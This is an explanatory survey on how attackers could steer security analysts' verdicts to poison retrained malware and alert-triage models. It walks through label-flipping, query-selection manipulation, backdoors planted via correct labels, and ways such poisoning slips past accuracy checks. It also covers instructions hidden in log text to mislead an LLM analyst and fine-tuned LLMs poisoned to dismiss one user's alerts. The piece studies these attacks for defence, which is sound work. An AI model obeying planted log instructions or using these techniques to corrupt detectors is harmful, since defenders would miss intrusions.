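# How attackers can exploit analysts' cognitive biases to corrupt retrained security models

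## How analysts' decisions retrain a security model

Security teams use machine-learning models to separate harmful activity on computers from ordinary activity. Malware detectors score files, intrusion detectors score network traffic and logins, and alert-ranking systems sort warnings from other tools by urgency. Attackers keep changing their methods, so a model misses more attacks over time, and its owners have to retrain it on recent examples. Each example needs a label, malicious or benign. Many of these labels come from security analysts, who investigate suspicious files, events and alerts, often in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems.

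This dependence on human verdicts gives attackers an indirect way to corrupt the model. Corrupting a model through its training data is called poisoning, and in the simplest case the attacker inserts or alters the records directly. An attacker without that access still creates the malware, emails and traffic that analysts examine. If this evidence leads an analyst to a wrong verdict, the analyst adds the error to the training data. These errors are partly predictable because cognitive biases make human judgement depart from the evidence in systematic ways. How much an attacker could gain depends on what happens to an analyst's verdict before the model is retrained.

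### One file's way through the loop

Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues documented one such loop from end to end in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015). They built a malware detector and tested it on 1.1 million distinct programs submitted between January 2012 and June 2014 to VirusTotal, a website that runs dozens of antivirus products on each file it receives. The system is now dated and its model is simple by current standards, but the paper describes every step at which a label enters the loop.

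Suppose the system receives a new Windows program that is malware, but no antivirus product recognises it yet. The system first turns the program into a long list of numbers, each recording a feature, which is a measurable property of the file. Some features describe the stored file, such as the software libraries it refers to, its digital signature, and any tool used to compress or disguise it. Others come from running the program in a sandbox, an isolated machine that logs which files the program writes, which settings it changes and which internet addresses it contacts. People choose these features and decide how to encode them. For example, Miller and colleagues grouped the number of files written into bins that grow by factors of three, so that an attacker could not change the feature by writing one file more or less.

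The current model scores a file by multiplying each feature by a weight fixed in earlier training and adding up the results. The system flags any file whose score exceeds a threshold. A false positive is a harmless file that the model flags, and a false negative is a malicious file that it misses. The detection rate is the share of malicious files that the model flags. It means little without the false positive rate, because lowering the threshold catches more malware but also flags more harmless files. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the model flags five of every thousand harmless files.

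Tuesday's file gets a fairly high score, but not high enough to be flagged, so it passes as benign (a false negative). It then joins all the earlier files in a database.

At the end of the week comes retraining, the fitting of a new version of the model to data that include the recent files. Every file now needs a label, the verdict that the training procedure will treat as correct, and Miller and colleagues merged labels from several places:

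- If the antivirus products agree that a file is malicious, the system accepts their verdict. Vendors err far more often by missing malware than by accusing harmless files. Among files scanned more than once, 29.6% gained at least five detections between the first scan and the last, and only 0.25% lost that many.
- If the products find nothing but the current model gives the file a score above a second, stricter cut-off, the system labels it malicious on the model's authority.
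- From the files that remain, the system sends the highest-scoring ones to a human reviewer, as many as the daily budget allows. It labels all the others benign without anyone having looked at them.

The third step is a form of active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the examples that a person should label. The rule it follows is the query strategy. A common rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the examples closest to the model's threshold, where the model is least sure. Chung, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Implementing Active Learning in Cybersecurity*, who tried active learning with ten analysts at a financial company, point out an awkward consequence: the analyst will probably be unsure about those cases as well. Miller and colleagues picked the most malicious-looking of the files that would otherwise count as benign, because only there could a review change a label. With 80 reviews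 a day and a false positive rate of 0.1%, uncertainty sampling on its own gave a detection rate 17 percentage points below that of their full method. (An attacker may also try to influence which files the rule selects.)

A file that scores high goes to a reviewer. If the reviewer changes its label to malicious, the next model puts more weight on the features that the file shares with other malware. Closely related files that arrive later are then more likely to score above the threshold.

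If the reviewer calls the file benign, its label stays the same, since the system would have labelled it benign anyway, but the label counts for more in training. Training searches for the feature weights that minimize the total penalty over all files. A file labelled benign with score *s* adds a penalty proportional to log(1 + e^*s*), which is close to zero for a very low score and climbs steadily as the score rises. Miller and colleagues multiplied that penalty by ten whenever the benign label came from the reviewer, because reviewed files are a small minority and the many noisier labels would otherwise outweigh them. The query strategy also deliberately picks files that look malicious to the model, so a benign verdict usually contradicts the model, and it takes a large penalty to move such a file back across the threshold.

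This weighting makes sense if the reviewer is right, but it helps the attacker if the reviewer has mistaken malware for a harmless program. Tuesday's file would have entered training as one ordinary benign example if nobody had reviewed it, but after the mistaken review it counts as ten. The settings add to the effect, because even an ordinary benign file carried about 33 times the penalty weight of a malicious one (0.16 against 0.0048). Miller and colleagues did not measure the effect of a single wrong "benign", but their formula gives it more weight in training than any other mistake a reviewer can make.

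### What the reviews were worth

With no reviews, the detector caught 72% of malware at a 0.5% false positive rate, about as good as the best antivirus products on VirusTotal. Ten accurate reviews a day raised that to 77%, and 80 raised it to 89%. The sample averaged roughly 1,200 new files a day, so 80 reviews covered about one file in fifteen. With 80 reviews a day, the detector also caught 42% of the malicious files that every antivirus product in the evaluation had missed on first submission.

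A few reviews can improve a detector this much because the other labels arrive late, and a good reviewer supplies correct labels before the antivirus industry works them out. When Miller and colleagues trained the unreviewed detector on labels collected months afterwards, its measured detection rate rose from 72% to 91%. No one could have reached that rate in practice, because those labels did not exist yet.

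Miller and colleagues, however, simulated the human reviewer by revealing the verdict that VirusTotal's products gave at least eight months after the file collection ended. They then added errors at fixed rates to imitate human mistakes. When the simulated reviewer recognised 90% of the malware and wrongly flagged 5% of the benign files, detection was 82%, which kept ten of the seventeen percentage points that error-free reviews had added. The researchers call the design robust to imperfect labellers, but they tested it against random errors, not errors that an attacker had steered towards chosen files.

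Real analysts' error rates vary with the task. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts in one European SOC six cases drawn from their own alarms, with no adversary trying to mislead them. The analysts correctly told true alarms from false ones in 83% of their answers, but only 39% of their explanations named the actual cause. The 83% neither confirms nor refutes the 90% in the simulation, because the sample was small and judging alarms differs from judging files. At the company Chung and colleagues studied, an outside vendor had trained a model on the company's manual labels for suspicious emails, and 96% of what the model flagged were false alarms. The researchers suspected that poor labels were one reason but could not prove it.

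### Analysts' verdicts in current systems

Malware detectors still get most of their labels from antivirus products. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) finds that these labels commonly come from security vendors or from services such as VirusTotal that pool vendors' verdicts. Human experts usually analyse a subset of files to identify new threats and unusual harmless programs, according to *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026). Active learning keeps that subset small. In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026), detectors for Android and Windows performed nearly as well with a tenth of the labels as with all of them. However, using fewer labels gives each one more influence on the model, so a wrong label can do more damage.

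Analysts have a more direct influence on models for triage, the quick first decision whether an alert is harmless or needs investigation. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a model in live use at Sophos, a security company that runs a SOC for many client organisations. The model predicts whether an analyst would open an investigation into a new alert, and if the probability is low enough, it closes the alert without showing it to an analyst. Analysts' past actions serve as both training labels and features. For each kind of alert, the system computes the share that analysts sent to investigation over the past day, week and month. These figures lag by at most five minutes, so a verdict can change the scores of similar alerts long before anyone retrains the model.

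Over six months and about 3.1 million alerts, the system cut the number that analysts saw by 61%, with a false negative rate of 1.36%. Turcotte and colleagues estimated that rate by sending analysts a sample of the alerts due for closure. They also keep automatically closed alerts out of later training so that the model does not learn from its own output. Both safeguards depend on analysts labelling alerts correctly. In all but two cases, other alerts exposed the incidents behind the wrongly closed ones, and in both exceptions the cause was an analyst's wrong label. Turcotte and colleagues describe an attack in which an intruder keeps imitating harmless activity until analysts label it benign. They consider it unlikely because they think a capable intruder would rather evade the detectors that raise the alerts, but they did not test this assumption.

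Freitas, Gharib and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* that Microsoft retrains a triage model every week on the grades that analysts at many customer organisations give to security incidents. When grades within an incident conflict, Microsoft uses the majority grade and counts a tie as a real threat. Microsoft has since used customers' grades to evaluate a newer detection agent as well. In *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot*, Freitas and Gharib (2026) report that the agent had a precision (the share of its alerts that were correct) of 80.1%, based on 1,088 grades from 208 organisations. A misled analyst would distort this figure as well as the triage model's training data.

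Some recent systems learn from analysts without fitting weights. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a method that rewrites the instructions of a triage agent based on a large language model, using analysts' daily decisions to dismiss or escalate alerts. The method accepts new instructions only if the agent, following them, misses none of the alerts that analysts escalated in a recent set of 100. If analysts had wrongly dismissed an intrusion, this rule would not block instructions that led the agent to dismiss it too, and the agent would get credit for doing so. Chen and colleagues present the analysts' labels as reflecting one company's assets and appetite for risk, not as universal truth.

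### Where the analyst chooses

Three biases recur in the research on expert judgement and matter most for these loops. Anchoring is the tendency for the first value or verdict a person sees to influence their later judgement. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, weigh or interpret evidence in ways that favour an existing belief. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or its lack of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. Each can affect any decision an analyst makes about a label or a feature.

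Analysts label data most visibly when they give a verdict on a file that the query strategy has picked. Dismissing an alert is also a labelling decision, though it may not feel like one to an analyst with a long queue. At Sophos, an alert that the analyst leaves out of an investigation becomes a benign example at once, whereas alerts inside an investigation generally get their labels after review and clean-up. Dismissals are hastier and get less checking, although customers report most labelling mistakes in time for someone to correct them before training. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) warns that a retraining loop can reinforce its own mistakes if dismissed alerts carry wrong labels. In the research prototype of *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026), analysts can add or correct labels at any time, and the system retrains when the model's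 accuracy against those labels falls below 90%. A wrong correction there affects both the training data and the accuracy check that triggers retraining.

Analysts choose a model's features less often than they give verdicts, but those choices last longer. Microsoft's security experts helped design the 67 numerical features of its 2024 triage model, and the model learns from every later verdict through those features. Analysts can now make such choices in ordinary prose. When they overrule Microsoft's current triage agent on an email alert, they can explain why and tell the agent to save the reason for similar emails. In its guidance, Microsoft asks them to be specific, for instance about the domain a genuine sender must use or the format of a recipient's address. The agent then stores the explanation along with the verdict, but the analysts in the study by Moosmann and colleagues often got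 their explanations wrong.

An expert's decision can also affect many organisations. *The Context Flywheel* (Plotnikov, Benhemo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that propose new ways of linking items in security data, such as matching a piece of cloud software to the deployment that created it. A human expert reviewed 656 proposals from 21 live environments and accepted 42%. Each accepted link becomes part of a model used in every customer's investigations, and the expert's recurring reasons for rejection become rules that can discard later proposals before anyone reads them.

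## When a human bias becomes an attack surface

Every analyst mislabels something now and then, and a retrained model usually survives it. An attacker who wants to corrupt the model through the analyst needs the mistakes to fall on particular examples and in a particular direction. The case that this can happen rests on four premises:

1. The attacker can shape what the analyst sees.
2. A cognitive bias then shifts the analyst's verdict in a direction the attacker can foresee.
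3. The shifted verdict changes the retrained model in the attacker's favour.
4. The checks already in place miss the change.

All four conditions have to hold in the same loop and for the same examples. In most poisoning experiments, the researchers flip the labels themselves, so the results show how wrong labels affect a model but not whether an attacker could have led an analyst to assign them.

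### Shaping what the analyst sees

This premise is the easiest to support because the attacker produces much of the evidence in a security investigation. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) assumes an attacker who has no credentials or internal network access and can only send traffic to the defender's internet-facing services. The defender's systems log that traffic, and an analyst later reads the log. In that paper, the analyst is a large language model, and the attacker hides instructions for it in the log text. A human analyst would not obey those instructions but would still read text the attacker wrote.

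Files reach labellers just as easily. AVID (2023), a public database of AI failures, records that someone used a code-rewriting tool to produce mutated copies of one ransomware program, which then appeared on VirusTotal. Some of the copies could not run but were still labelled as part of that ransomware family.

It is harder to establish how much of the evidence the attacker controls. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) ask researchers to specify which examples and features an attacker can change, and by how much, given that malware has to keep working. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) give the example of a spammer, who writes the whole message but cannot fully determine its route or arrival time and has no control over the data that mail servers add on the way. A good analyst knows this and looks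 at the parts the attacker could not change. Researchers therefore have to show both that an attacker can write to the log and that analysts base their verdicts on the part the attacker wrote.

### Shifting the verdict in a foreseeable direction

The right experiment would give two groups of analysts the same case, add a misleading cue for one group, and compare the verdicts. The cue has to cause mistakes that help the attacker, so showing that analysts make mistakes is not enough. A clumsy attempt to look harmless may make an analyst more suspicious, and the next model, trained on those verdicts, would then learn to catch the attacker's files.

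Experts may rarely fall for such cues. Huang and colleagues took a similar view of users whose labels train a spam filter. They thought it would be hard to trick users into marking spam as legitimate, and more realistic to trick them into marking legitimate mail as spam. They therefore dropped the first kind of attack and built the second, using emails full of ordinary words that a user would probably mark as spam. The filter then learned to block ordinary mail.

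That was a judgement of plausibility, not a measurement, and it concerned people sorting their own inboxes. Machine labellers show a similar asymmetry. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* describes submitting 30 doctored harmless programs and 30 doctored pieces of malware to VirusTotal. The harmless programs drew enough detections to pass the usual thresholds for a malicious label. Detections of the malware fell sharply, but the paper calls that result only a potential risk.

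In a SOC, the asymmetry may well be reversed. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, imagine a team that can discard about 90% of its alerts. An analyst there would need little persuading that the next alert is a false alarm too. Even with nobody trying to mislead them, the 12 analysts whom Moosmann and colleagues tested misjudged 17% of their own SOC's alarms. The whole argument depends heavily on how far an attacker could raise that figure, which is an empirical question.

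### Changing the model

A single wrong label rarely matters. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports experiments that flipped between 5% and 20% of the labels on small pictures of digits and clothes. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 percentage points of accuracy. Linear models lost more, but flipping 5% of the labels lowered one model's accuracy on the digits by less than three points. Miller and colleagues' malware detector likewise kept more than half the benefit of its reviews when the simulated reviewer made random mistakes.

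An attacker's errors differ from these in where they fall. Take a team that reviews 560 files a week, and suppose the files come in 56 groups of ten similar ones. Suppose also that the model treats each group alike and follows the majority of its labels. At a 10% error rate the reviewers make 56 mistakes. If the mistakes fall at random, the chance that a given group gets six or more wrong labels is

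P(X ≥ 6) = Σ C(10, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(10−*k*), for *k* from 6 to 10, which is about 0.00015.

If the reviewers' 56 errors are scattered at random across the 56 groups, the chance of even one wrong majority in a week is less than 1%. If the same errors are concentrated, they can mislabel all 10 files in five groups and six files in another, giving six groups the wrong majority. The reviewers' accuracy is 90% in both cases, so a supervisor who rechecks 28 files at random should expect about three mistakes either way.

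The example assumes that the attacker gets every verdict they want, which no attacker does. Suppose a misleading cue raises the error rate on one group from 10% to 30%, with each file still judged separately. The chance of a wrong majority in that group rises about 300-fold, but only to 0.047. The chance is 0.38 at a 50% error rate and 0.85 at 70%. A bias that shows up clearly in an experiment could still be too weak to affect a retrained model.

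The example also makes honest analysts look more reliable than they are, because it assumes their errors are independent. An analyst who misunderstands one kind of installer will mislabel all ten copies. Clusters of errors are therefore common even without an attacker, but an attacker can choose which files are mislabeled together.

The example assumes a model that takes majority votes within tidy groups, which real models do not do, so it needs experimental support. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) trained a small neural network to recognise vehicles by sound and relabelled 48 trucks as cars, 0.5% of the data. The network then misclassified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. However, trucks were rare in the recordings, and those 48 were about a quarter of the trucks in the training set. It is also a little odd that relabelling 192 trucks, roughly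 all of them, gave the same 95.7%.

Karlsen and Eilertsen tested a setting closer to a SOC. They fine-tuned two language models to sort invented alerts, using about a thousand ordinary examples plus some 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice that were all mislabelled as benign. Both models then dismissed every malicious alert from Alice in the test. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one model already missed 20% of those alerts when trained on clean labels, and the other missed 71%. Both poisoned models scored 82.7% overall, while a model that dismissed everything would have scored about 85% on alerts with the original mix. Karlsen and Eilertsen do not report how the poisoned models handled other users' attacks.

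The most convincing results come from attacks in which nobody flipped a label by hand. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* changed the few bytes in each file that antivirus products react to, until all 13 products tested gave the wrong verdict. The changes made little difference to the features that machine-learning detectors use. After training on these files and slight variants of them, eight detectors misjudged, on average, 92.08% of the 60 original programs targeted, even though the poisoned files for each target made up only 0.06% of the training data. *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) did something similar to Android detectors, and in some configurations five doctored clones of a harmless app were enough to get the original flagged as malware. Both attacks fooled automated labellers, so neither study shows whether a human analyst would have made the same mistake.

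How many wrong verdicts an attacker needs seems to depend mostly on how many similar files are correctly labeled. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2 E2025, notes that in attacks on a subpopulation of similar examples, the number of poisoned examples grows in proportion to the size of that subpopulation. One wrong label on a common type of file is harmless, but a few could determine how the retrained model classifies a new malware family of which analysts have reviewed perhaps a dozen files.

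### Getting past the checks

The most obvious check on a new version of a model is to measure its overall accuracy before it goes live. This check is limited because, as Dahme points out, misclassifying every member of a class that makes up a fraction β of the test data lowers accuracy by at most β, as long as the model does no worse on everything else. For example, a detector that misses every file of a family making up 0.3% of the test set loses at most 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, the average F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, fell by no more than 0.15 points.

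Breaking accuracy down by class would have exposed Dahme's attack at once. This check works less well if nobody has yet identified the new family as a separate class, or if the same misled analysts labelled the test data.

Another common precaution is to clean the training data with the current model. Huang and colleagues simulated this with an anomaly detector for a large computer network, retraining it every week after removing whatever the previous version had flagged. Their attacker injected a little extra traffic and increased the amount each week, so each version learned to classify as normal what the last had let through. When the injected traffic grew by 5% a week, the detector became much worse within a few weeks at spotting the flood that the attacker was preparing.

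In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) traced the failure of such checks to the model used to measure similarity. They tested an attack that changes only the labels, on 3% of a set of 50,000 images. For each image, their check finds the most similar images and counts how many have a different label. When they measured similarity with a model trained on the suspect labels, the check scored an AUROC of 0.546. AUROC is the probability that the check rates a randomly chosen wrong label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. With features from a public image model that had never seen the labels, the same check scored 0.967.

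The fourth premise therefore holds only for checks that inherit the error, and a defender can build checks that do not. Even so, when Dey and Islam deleted the suspicious examples and retrained, about a quarter of the attack survived on three of the four pairs of image classes they had attacked. Their attacker also left the images unchanged, whereas someone trying to fool an analyst will usually have altered the file.

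Time also helps the defender, because people often discover a successful intrusion and then correct the label. At Sophos, customers report most labelling mistakes before the next training run. But the attacker only needs the wrong label to last until the intrusion it was meant to hide.

### Telling the attack from its neighbours

Several better-known problems look similar from a distance.

| | Does the labeller mean to be right? | Is the stored label wrong? | Does the attacker change the model? |
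|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting an analyst's bias | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bribed or malicious insider | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tampering with stored labels | Yes | Yes, after the fact | Yes |
| Clean-label poisoning | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evasion of a finished model | No labeller involved | No | No |
| Phishing of ordinary users | No labeller involved | No | No |
| Statistical bias in a dataset | Yes | Sometimes | No attacker |

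Huang and colleagues treat users who mislabel on purpose as a separate insider threat. The distinction matters because a bribed analyst and an honest but misled one can produce training data that looks identical. Vetting staff and comparing them with their peers may expose the bribed analyst, but it will do little about the honest one, especially if the peers saw the same misleading evidence.

Dahme considers an attacker with write access to the files that hold the labels, and proposes detecting tampering with cryptographic signatures that become invalid if anyone alters a label after it was recorded. But if an analyst was fooled into recording the wrong label, its signature will still be valid.

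In clean-label poisoning, the labels are correct, so rechecking them would find no errors. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes images that a person would label correctly but that change how the model classifies one chosen target. It can be hard to tell whether a label is correct. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) describes an attacker who sends ordinary-looking emails from a blacklisted address. The filter labels them as spam because of the address and learns to associate ordinary words with spam. The labels are arguably correct, and the attack does not require anyone to make a mistake.

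The same file can both evade a detector and exploit a reviewer's bias. In the review loop example, the malware that the detector missed on Tuesday had so far only evaded it. It began to corrupt the next model when the reviewer labelled it benign. Phishing may exploit the same weaknesses of judgement, but the attacker gets a password or a payment rather than a corrupted model. If the victim also presses "not spam" and a filter learns from that button, the victim is labelling training data too.

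Statistical bias has little in common with cognitive bias beyond the name. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists unrepresentative samples and inaccurate labels among the field's ordinary pitfalls, which arise without an attacker. They still matter here because a handful of wrong verdicts has the most effect on file types with few examples.

### A deceived labeller in the NIST taxonomy

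NIST's scheme sorts attacks by the stage of learning they affect and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Most of it applies easily to attacks that steer an analyst. These are attacks on training, and they violate integrity if the aim is to get malware through, or availability if the aim is to overwhelm defenders with false alarms.

Attacks that mislead analysts are hard to classify by "label limit", the capability that describes an attacker's control over labels. Vassilev and colleagues say that regular poisoning assumes control over the labels of the poisoned examples, while clean-label poisoning assumes none. An attacker who misleads an analyst falls between the two, with a better-than-usual chance of getting a wrong label. The attacker's access matches clean-label poisoning, but the result is label flipping. Vassilev and colleagues' own example of clean-label poisoning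 is malware that attackers submit to a platform where antivirus signatures supply the labels. The two descriptions conflict only when someone can fool the labeller. Lan and colleagues noticed this gap and called their own attack "label spoofing", since the attacker neither assigns the label nor leaves it correct. MITRE D3FEND's *Poison AI/ML Training for Evasion*, an entry in a public catalogue of security techniques, lists label flipping as a way to poison security monitoring but doesn't specify who flips the labels.

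Control over labels makes targeted poisoning easy. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker with that control only has to insert several mislabeled examples, which is why researchers have mostly studied the harder clean-label version. An attacker who can get an analyst to choose the wrong label even half the time has much of that control without breaking into any system.

Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because it requires control over the training process. The exceptions they document are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Google's Gmail spam filter and the VirusTotal ransomware case, all of which involved systems that kept updating on data from outsiders. A triage model retrained every week on analysts' verdicts also takes in data from outsiders, but an analyst judges it first, so the difficulty of poisoning the model depends on how much protection the analyst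 provides.

### Two hard cases

Suppose an intruder signs malware with a stolen certificate and forges a record showing that an administrator approved it. The analyst checks both, weighs them sensibly and calls the file benign. The model learns the same thing it would have learned from a biased analyst, but this analyst was not biased, because the verdict followed from the evidence. If an ideal reasoner with the same evidence would have reached the same verdict, the attack is forgery. Training analysts to reason better will not stop it, although a source of evidence the intruder cannot reach might. Actual cases are usually mixed. The makers of Olympic Destroyer, the malware that struck the 2018 Winter Olympics, planted false clues to its origin, and how badly such clues mislead an investigator depends on how soon the investigator stops looking for others.

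When a tired analyst dismisses a real alert at the end of a long shift, the mistake is a random labelling error if no attacker influenced the fatigue or the timing of the alert, even if an intruder happens to benefit. The error is no longer random if the intruder caused the fatigue. MITRE D3FEND's *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* describes adversaries who flood a system with junk so that analysts waste time on false detections. This raises the error rate across the whole queue, which by itself is closer to sabotage than to steering the model. It becomes a targeted attack when the intruder times the alerts that matter to arrive while tired analysts are dismissing nearly everything. The attack is also targeted if the intruder doesn't cause the fatigue but knows when the night shift gets tired and waits for it.

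## How attackers influence which items analysts review

Security teams can review only a small part of what their systems record, and attackers can influence which part they review and how closely. If a team uses active learning, an attacker can craft items that the query strategy will pick for review. In an ordinary alert queue, an attacker can keep real attacks so rare that analysts stop expecting them, or trigger so many alerts that analysts have to rush.

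### Getting an item picked for review

If a detector gives each file a probability *p* of being malicious, uncertainty sampling picks the file with *p* closest to 0.5. Files with *p* = 0.5 lie on the model's decision boundary. A label near the boundary is more useful for training than one far from it, because it can move the boundary. An analyst who examines a file with *p* = 0.99 will usually confirm the model's answer.

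Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, compared three versions of the rule. Least confidence picks the item whose most probable class has the lowest probability. Margin sampling picks the item with the smallest gap between its two most probable classes. Entropy sampling picks the item with the highest *H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ, where *p*ₖ is the probability of class *k*. With only two classes, malicious and benign, all three rank items identically, because each depends only on how far the probability of malicious is from 0.5. With logarithms to base 2, a file at 0.5 has an entropy of 1 and a file at 0.9 has an entropy of 0.47. With more classes, such as malware families, the rankings can differ.

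Malware researchers rely on such rules because labels are scarce. *CITADEL* (2025), a paper on an Android malware detector, describes earlier work that used uncertainty-based selection to keep up with changing malware. The system in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023) reached an F1 score of 89% with only 50 new labels a month. Each item that an attacker gets into that system's review queue therefore uses up 2% of the month's labels, even if the analyst labels it correctly.

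Items near the boundary are often the hardest for people too, because analysts and models use some of the same evidence. A remote-support program and a remote-control trojan both let someone else operate the computer, so a file with some features of each is hard for both the model and the analyst to classify. A misleading cue probably influences the analyst most on such a file, since there is little clear evidence to outweigh it. But a file can also be near the boundary because the model's training data included few like it, and an experienced analyst may recognise that file quickly.

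An attacker can use either situation. If the item is ambiguous to everyone, the attacker can hope for a wrong label. If it is unclear only to the model, the analyst will probably label it correctly, and the attacker has to gain something from the correct label. (The malware detector that Brad Miller's group built picks the highest-scoring unflagged files instead, so there the attacker would need a file that looks bad to the model and fine to the reviewer.)

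### Does the labeller have to make mistakes?

Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues raised this problem early, in *Adversarial Active Learning* (2014). They argued that security needs active learning more than most fields do, because attackers constantly produce new content that someone has to label, but that active learning also adds weaknesses of its own. Their paper posed open problems and proposed a software testbed for studying these weaknesses.

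The paper's demonstration of an attack was the subject of a dispute with another group, led by a different Miller. David Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017) write in *Adversarial Learning* that the attacker adds one item in each round of labelling. The item lies close to the current boundary, so uncertainty sampling picks it. Among such items, the attacker chooses the one whose label will reduce accuracy most.

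David Miller and colleagues objected that the attacker knew the true distribution of features and classes, which nobody knows in practice, and the exact state of the classifier after every round. They also objected that the example had only two features. Their main objection was that the attack seemed to work only because the labeller made mistakes, and they thought frequent mistakes were unrealistic. They inferred this from a description they found unclear because it did not link the labels to either the best possible rule or the true class probabilities.

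If they were right, the 2014 attack becomes more relevant to analysts, because an attacker with a misleading cue wants a labeller who errs on ambiguous items. The demonstration would still leave out the difficult step, however, because it would assume the mistakes without showing how anyone could cause them.

David Miller and colleagues then tested whether an attacker could do harm without any labelling mistakes. Their first experiment used the same kind of two-dimensional data as the 2014 paper. Each class was a cloud of points with a standard deviation of 1, centred two units from a vertical axis, with one class on each side. The axis is the best possible boundary, although about 2.3% of points fall on the wrong side of it. The learner was a linear support vector machine, which finds the straight line that separates two classes with the widest gap. It started with ten labelled points and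 190 unlabelled ones, selected one point at a time for labelling, and retrained after each label.

A fixed rule, not a person, labelled every point according to its side of the axis. The attacker knew all the data and the current line, and in each round added a point on that line whose label would help the learner as little as possible. Uncertainty sampling picked the attacker's point every time. David Miller and colleagues had called some of the attacker's knowledge unrealistic in the earlier paper, but they dropped only the assumption that the attacker knew the true distribution.

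After nine labels, the learner's line had tilted visibly away from the axis. Over ten repetitions, the attack made the classifier less accurate for roughly the first 15 labels, after which the damage disappeared. Once the learner's line was nearly right, the attacker's points lay close to the true boundary, where correct labels could help the learner. Because the labels were accurate, the attack only delayed learning. David Miller and colleagues add that labelling mistakes would probably make the harm last, but they did not test this.

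The second experiment used images of handwritten 5s and 6s, each with 784 pixels. The researchers replaced the person with a classifier trained on the whole collection, which correctly distinguished every genuine 5 from every genuine 6. The learner again began with ten labels, and the attack delayed it much more than it had on the simple data.

The attacker's images were not real digits, though, and some looked like a 5 and a 6 printed on top of each other. Such an image has no true class, so the labeller avoided mistakes only in that it applied its own rule consistently. A person might well have answered "neither", and David Miller and colleagues point out that human labellers can reject items they cannot classify. The result therefore applies best to systems that force a choice between two labels.

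They also tested a defence called the mixed query strategy. In each round, the learner uses uncertainty sampling with probability 1 − *q*. With probability *q*, it picks the item with the highest expected utility, meaning the one whose label should most improve predictions across all the data. The attacker's items were designed to have the lowest expected utility, so the learner would pick them almost only in the uncertainty sampling rounds. At *q* = 0.75, those rounds account for about a quarter of all reviews.

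Mixing the two selection rules largely defeated the attack in both experiments. Under attack, the error rate fell as *q* rose from 0.25 to 0.75, while *q* made little difference without an attack. Selecting by expected utility alone also resisted the attack, but it drew too many items from one class and produced a worse decision boundary. Random selection held up well under attack but did worse than the mixtures when there was no attack. The test favoured the defence because the attacker had prepared only for uncertainty sampling. An attacker who knew about the mixture could try to craft items that scored well on both rules.

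In their later review, David Miller, Xiang and Kesidis wrote that the 2014 attack works if the labels are somewhat noisy, and they again recommended adding randomness to how items are selected. They also noted that researchers usually assume the labeller is accurate. That assumption is reasonable for studying algorithms, but it leaves out the analyst's errors of judgement.

### Items that confuse only the model

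An attack called Double-Cross depends on the labeller being right. It aims to plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the model assign the attacker's chosen class to anything containing it, while the model behaves normally on everything else. Its designers give the example of a classifier that screens online adverts. An attacker uploads acceptable adverts with a faint pattern in the image. The model is unsure about them, so a reviewer checks them and correctly marks them as acceptable. After retraining, the model associates the pattern with acceptable adverts, and the attacker can add it to an advert that breaks the rules.

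The pattern has to be faint enough for people to ignore but still make the model uncertain enough that the item is sent for labeling. In simulations with a large collection of photographs, the pattern caused the retrained model to predict the attacker's class more than 90% of the time, although fewer than 0.1% of the training images carried it. When the attacker could see only the model's final answers, the average success rates on two collections of much smaller images were 68% and 48%.

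In one part of this work, the designers set up their own classifier on Amazon's SageMaker, a commercial machine-learning platform, and had crowd workers label 1,000 images, 210 of which carried the pattern. Three workers saw each image, and nobody had warned them about tampering. All the altered images passed the platform's default rule for selecting items. The workers gave 206 of them the label the attacker wanted and marked the other four as unsure. They labelled 99.1% of the unaltered images correctly.

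This shows that people overlook a faint pattern when they have no reason to look for one, but no cognitive bias was involved. The workers' labels were correct, because a photograph of a camper van with a faint pattern is still one of a camper van. The designers also did not retrain a model on the workers' answers. They inferred the effect from their simulations, which had assumed that people would supply the same labels.

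Zhi and colleagues studied a similar attack with correct labels, also on images. A program, not a person, supplied the true labels. The researchers hid a pattern in 0.5% or 1% of a pool of unlabelled images and adjusted those images to make the model less certain about them. The model could request labels for a tenth of the pool. The highest success rate was 94%, but the best result on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, was 48% with 0.5% of the pool poisoned.

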